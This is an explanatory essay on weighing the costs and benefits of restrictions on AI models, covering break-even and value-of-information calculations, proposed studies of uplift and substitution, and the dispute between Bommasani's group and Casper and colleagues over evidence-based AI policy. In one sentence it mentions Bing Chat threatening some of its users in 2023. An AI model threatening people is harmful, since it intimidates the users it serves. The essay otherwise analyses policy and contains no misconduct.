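Break-even analysis starts from the cost of a measure and works out what would have to be true for the measure to be worth it. Jackson and David Frelinger applied this approach to AI in an October 2025 RAND report, *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters*. RAND's summary describes the approach as a way to consider when prevention, mitigation and response would justify their costs. The report uses past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters to sketch plausible AI incidents, with costs from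 millions of dollars to billions or more.

Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million a year, including lost benefits. It breaks even if it prevents ten $10 million incidents a year, or one $1 billion incident every ten years. All these figures are invented.

The method also works when two numbers are unknown. If a safeguard costs $100 million a year and is meant to prevent a $100 billion disaster, two numbers determine whether it is justified: the yearly probability of the disaster and the share of that risk the safeguard removes. Their product must be at least 0.1 percent. A 1 percent risk cut by a tenth would be enough, as would a 0.2 percent risk cut by half. Someone who rejects the safeguard has to say which of the two numbers is too high.

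Modelling by the economist Charles Jones suggests spending at least 1 percent of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, on reducing the risk that AI causes human extinction, and over 20 percent in some scenarios (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). He uses Covid-19 as a comparison, because people gave up a great deal to avoid a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3 percent.

A rough calculation shows why the recommended sum is so large. Spending $310 billion comes to about $900 per American. If a life is worth $10 million, that spending breaks even when it lowers each person's chance of death by about 1 in 11,000. If the risk of extinction is 1 percent, a year's spending has to remove only about a hundredth of that risk to break even. It is hard to know whether the money would achieve even that. Jones's figure also covers every way AI could cause extinction, and misuse is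 only one of them.

### How much is an answer worth?

Suppose a restriction on a model costs $20 million in lost benefits. It averts $50 million of harm if the model gives attackers high uplift, but only $5 million if uplift is low. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Restricting the model therefore gains $30 million if uplift is high and loses $15 million if it is low. If p is the probability of high uplift, the restriction pays on average when:

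30p > 15(1 − p)

This holds when p is above one-third. If p is 40 percent, restricting gains $3 million on average, so a government that has to decide today should restrict.

If the government could first find out whether uplift was high, it would restrict only if it was. It would then have a 40 percent chance of gaining $30 million and would otherwise gain nothing, for an average gain of $12 million. That is $9 million more than it could expect if it decided without knowing, so a study that settled the question would be worth up to that much. Economists call this the value of information.

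| Probability of high uplift | Best choice without a study | Average gain without a study | Average gain with the answer | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Allow | $0 | $3m | $3m |
| 33.3% | Either | $0 | $10m | $10m |
| 40% | Restrict | $3m | $12m | $9m |
| 90% | Restrict | $25.5m | $27m | $1.5m |

An answer is worth most when the decision is close. Real studies are worth less than these figures because their results are sometimes wrong. If the study were right only 80 percent of the time, its value at 40 percent would fall from $9 million to $4.8 million.

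At 40 percent, the government should restrict the model now, commission the study, and lift the restriction if uplift turns out to be low. Releasing first and studying later works badly for a model with downloadable weights, because nobody can recall the copies.

The example also shows how facts can end a practical dispute between people who still have different values. Suppose someone counts a dollar of harm as w times as bad as a dollar of lost benefit. If uplift is high, anyone whose w is above 0.4 should support the restriction, including benefit-first advocates who weigh harms and benefits equally. If uplift is low, only people whose w is above 4 should still support it, and they would restrict the model whatever the study found.

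### Designing the missing studies

Uplift trials already exist, but most have tested novices, and some were too small. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, 6.6 percent of the people without AI finished the core tasks. By a standard formula, a trial would need about 320 people per group, about four times as many as that trial had, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Trained biologists, whom most earlier trials left out, would be more likely to finish. If 30 percent of them succeeded without AI, about 40 people per group would be enough for the same chance of detecting a doubling. The tasks could still be harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones.

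Measuring substitution requires several companies to cooperate. When one company tightens a safeguard, its competitors could compare how many similar requests they receive in the weeks before and after. Suppose the company blocks 100 more malicious requests a week and its competitors receive 60 more. That suggests about 60 percent of the blocked requests moved to competitors. The competitors should also count requests on unrelated subjects, to check whether all their traffic was growing. This method misses anyone who switches to a downloaded model, so it would probably underestimate substitution.

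Substitution also gets easier over time. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models people who weigh the value of an AI capability against the cost of acquiring it. The cost falls as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads, so more people have a reason to acquire the capability. In an invented example, a gang values a hacking capability at $1 million, and reproducing it costs $16 million now, but the cost halves every year. After four years, the cost has fallen to what the capability is worth to the gang. A control that doubled the cost would delay the gang by only one year. To find out how long a real control lasts, researchers could repeatedly measure the cost of matching the same score on a harmless benchmark.

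A study of safeguards should measure harm as well as refusals. Britain's refund rule applied to every payment firm at once, so there was no control group. A regulator could introduce the next such rule in stages, choosing the order of firms at random. Banks could also test payment delays. For large first payments to new accounts, they could randomly apply either a warning alone or a warning and a four-hour hold, then compare how much money customers lost in each group. This would separate the effect of the delay from that of other measures banks introduced over the same period.

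Waiting lists could help measure the benefits lost to restrictions. If more qualified security firms apply for a restricted model than the company can approve, it could choose among them by lottery. Six months later, researchers could compare how many flaws had been repaired by clients of the approved firms and by clients of the firms still waiting. The difference would be a fair estimate of how many fewer flaws were repaired because of the wait. To measure the effect on ordinary users, a company could review a random sample of blocked requests and ask the users whose requests were legitimate whether they finished the task another way, and how much longer it took.

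Nobody can run a trial of extreme harm, but Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs*, proposes estimating its cost with a method from terrorism insurance. The US government has for years required insurers to put a price on hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter wants it to do the same for the most severe AI risks. One way would be to write detailed scenarios and ask underwriters, who assess risks for insurers, to estimate the probability and cost of each. Officials would then combine the estimates into a range.

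The results would still be judgements. But if two teams priced the same scenario separately and their figures differed by a factor of ten, officials would at least know how uncertain the estimate was. Researchers could also ask the underwriters to forecast less severe events that should happen more often, such as failed attacks, and check whether the forecasts were accurate.

The speed of adaptation is easier to measure, because much of it can be calculated from dates. For software, researchers can record how long maintainers take to fix a flaw and how long hospitals take to install the fix. For biology, they can track the share of DNA orders that companies screen, and compare how quickly it grows with how quickly open models catch up with the best ones. CNAS recommends regular emergency exercises with government, companies and non-profit groups. These could reveal other delays, such as officials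 not knowing whom to call.

### What is known about the benefits?

The evidence on AI's benefits has some of the same weaknesses as the evidence on misuse. Companies like to publicise their successes, and it is easier to count users than improvements. For example, Jackson cites a 2026 Deloitte survey of companies already using AI, in which almost a quarter said they used AI agents at least moderately. This suggests many firms find agents useful, but it doesn't measure how much more those firms produce.

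RAND's *The Future of AI Policy Is the Future of Competing Demands* finds that AI could improve productivity growth and the federal debt. These are projections, so they don't show how much AI has helped so far. Time saved on a task is also an incomplete measure, because workers may spend some of it checking the AI's output. A better study would compare output per hour at similar firms that adopted the same tool at different times.

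In health, AI should be judged by whether patients live longer or recover faster. A model can diagnose a disease more accurately without helping anyone if the hospital has no treatment or no free beds. Hospitals could introduce a tool in random order and compare their patients' outcomes. Drug discovery is harder to assess because candidates spend years in trials. Counting approved drugs would miss the future benefits of those still in trials, while counting promising molecules would include many that will fail.

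Scientific results vary in the same way. Mathematicians can use a correct proof as soon as someone has checked it, but a predicted material has to work in a laboratory first. In both cases, an estimate of AI's contribution should allow for what scientists would have found without AI.

The flaws that defenders patched through Project Glasswing are among the better-documented benefits, though other models might have found many of them.

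Judging a particular restriction requires an estimate of the marginal benefit at stake, which is what legitimate users lose when they have to use the next-best tool. Even a perfect estimate of AI's total benefits would not be enough, because it would include benefits the restriction doesn't affect. For example, a filter on virology questions doesn't stop anyone from using AI for accounting.

Governments sometimes commission estimates of what a rule will cost. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* describes how California had economists estimate the cost of new regulations that require businesses to assess the risks of some uses of personal data. Businesses can often predict how much staff time such an assessment will take. The harm from a medicine arriving late is much harder to predict, but a break-even calculation for a restriction on an AI model has to include both.

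### Should governments wait for better evidence?

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 colleagues argued that governments should require strong evidence of a risk before adopting policies that commit them heavily. In July 2025 Bommasani and a slightly larger group developed the argument, calling for policy based on evidence that is both credible and actionable, meaning it helps someone decide what to do. Studies of marginal risk are a good example, because they can identify which dangers are new and where to intervene.

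Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell responded to the 2024 article in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They agree that evidence is indispensable, but argue that demanding too much of it can delay the rules that would produce more. They also think the available evidence is biased, partly because companies choose what to disclose. For example, Microsoft never published a report on why Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023.

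Risks that have not yet caused a disaster are also easy to neglect. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it exploded on its tenth flight, and Casper and colleagues say those successes contributed to engineers neglecting safety warnings. Nine successes are weak evidence of safety because, by a standard statistical test, they are compatible with a chance of disaster as high as 28 percent per flight.

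Industries that face regulation also have a reason to keep asking for more research. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used scientific uncertainty to delay action, as both groups of researchers acknowledge. Casper and colleagues add that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had ties to companies that it did not disclose. An updated version says only that several authors have unlisted affiliations. Readers should know about such ties, but they don't show that the article's argument is wrong.

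Casper and colleagues expect the bias to favour AI. They cite an analysis that found 100 influential machine-learning papers stressed technical performance far more than users' rights or ethical principles. But the same difficulties can also hide the harm from restrictions, as with Tabarrok's "invisible graveyard". A government that acted only on documented effects would therefore overlook losses from both AI and restrictions on it.

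The two groups agree on more than their criticisms of each other suggest. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a ban, but think it is a reason to introduce process regulation sooner. Bommasani's group also rejects waiting passively, and recommends testing before release, monitoring after it, and more disclosure.

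The harder case is a burdensome restriction against a severe but poorly documented risk. Requiring strong evidence would usually postpone the restriction. The value-of-information example suggests it is better to ask whether the risk is above the break-even point. In that example, restricting the model is the better choice at a 40 percent probability of high uplift, even though high uplift has not been proved. At 20 percent, allowing the model is better, unless harm deserves extra weight.

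### Policies that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues propose 15 policies that would produce evidence, and several of them overlap with the recommendations of Bommasani's group. Together with a proposal from CNAS, they would help answer most of the factual questions:

| Policy | What it would help to measure |
|---|---|
| Independent tests before release | Uplift |
| Legal protection for outside researchers | How easily people can get past safeguards |
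| Regular reports on how people use released models | Benefits, and some substitution |
| Compulsory incident reports | How often harm happens, and whether safeguards reduce it |
| Reviews after each serious incident | Speed of adaptation |

Outside researchers need protection because testing a safeguard often means trying to defeat it, which usually breaks the AI company's terms. A researcher who finds a weakness could lose access or be sued. Bommasani's group recommends protecting researchers who follow agreed rules and disclose problems responsibly, as US law already does for some security research.

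In February 2025, Casper and colleagues compared Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the US. Only the EU required developers to report on the uses and effects of their models after release. None of the seven fully required independent risk assessments.

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* warns that the scope of this duty is legally uncertain and depends on one definition. If regulators read that definition narrowly enough to exclude near misses, they will learn about some dangers only after someone gets hurt.

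Companies also have a reason not to write down risks. Casper and colleagues quote a legal warning that an engineer's email about a possible design fault can later help someone sue the company. A duty to document risks makes it harder to say nothing, but a company can still write something vague. They therefore want courts to be able to compare a developer's documents with those of its peers, so that an unusually thin risk assessment could count against the developer.

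They call the downside of making developers register large models practically negligible. That is plausible for a registration form, but less so for an independent risk assessment, which takes skilled staff and could delay a release. They reply that the leading developers have already promised to do many of these things. Smaller developers may not have, so a rule that applies only to the largest models would avoid much of the burden. In the invented example, knowing whether uplift is high is worth $9 million, so a reporting rule that reliably settled the question for $2 million would be well worth having.

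Such laws may be slow to arrive. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* asked 24 US experts in early 2025 about 11 kinds of legal and policy measures. The experts had limited optimism that most were feasible or desirable, and became more sceptical over the three rounds. RAND concluded that progress may depend on individual states and on voluntary action. Some of the missing studies could begin voluntarily. An AI company could hold a lottery among qualified applicants, and its competitors could start counting the requests it turns away.
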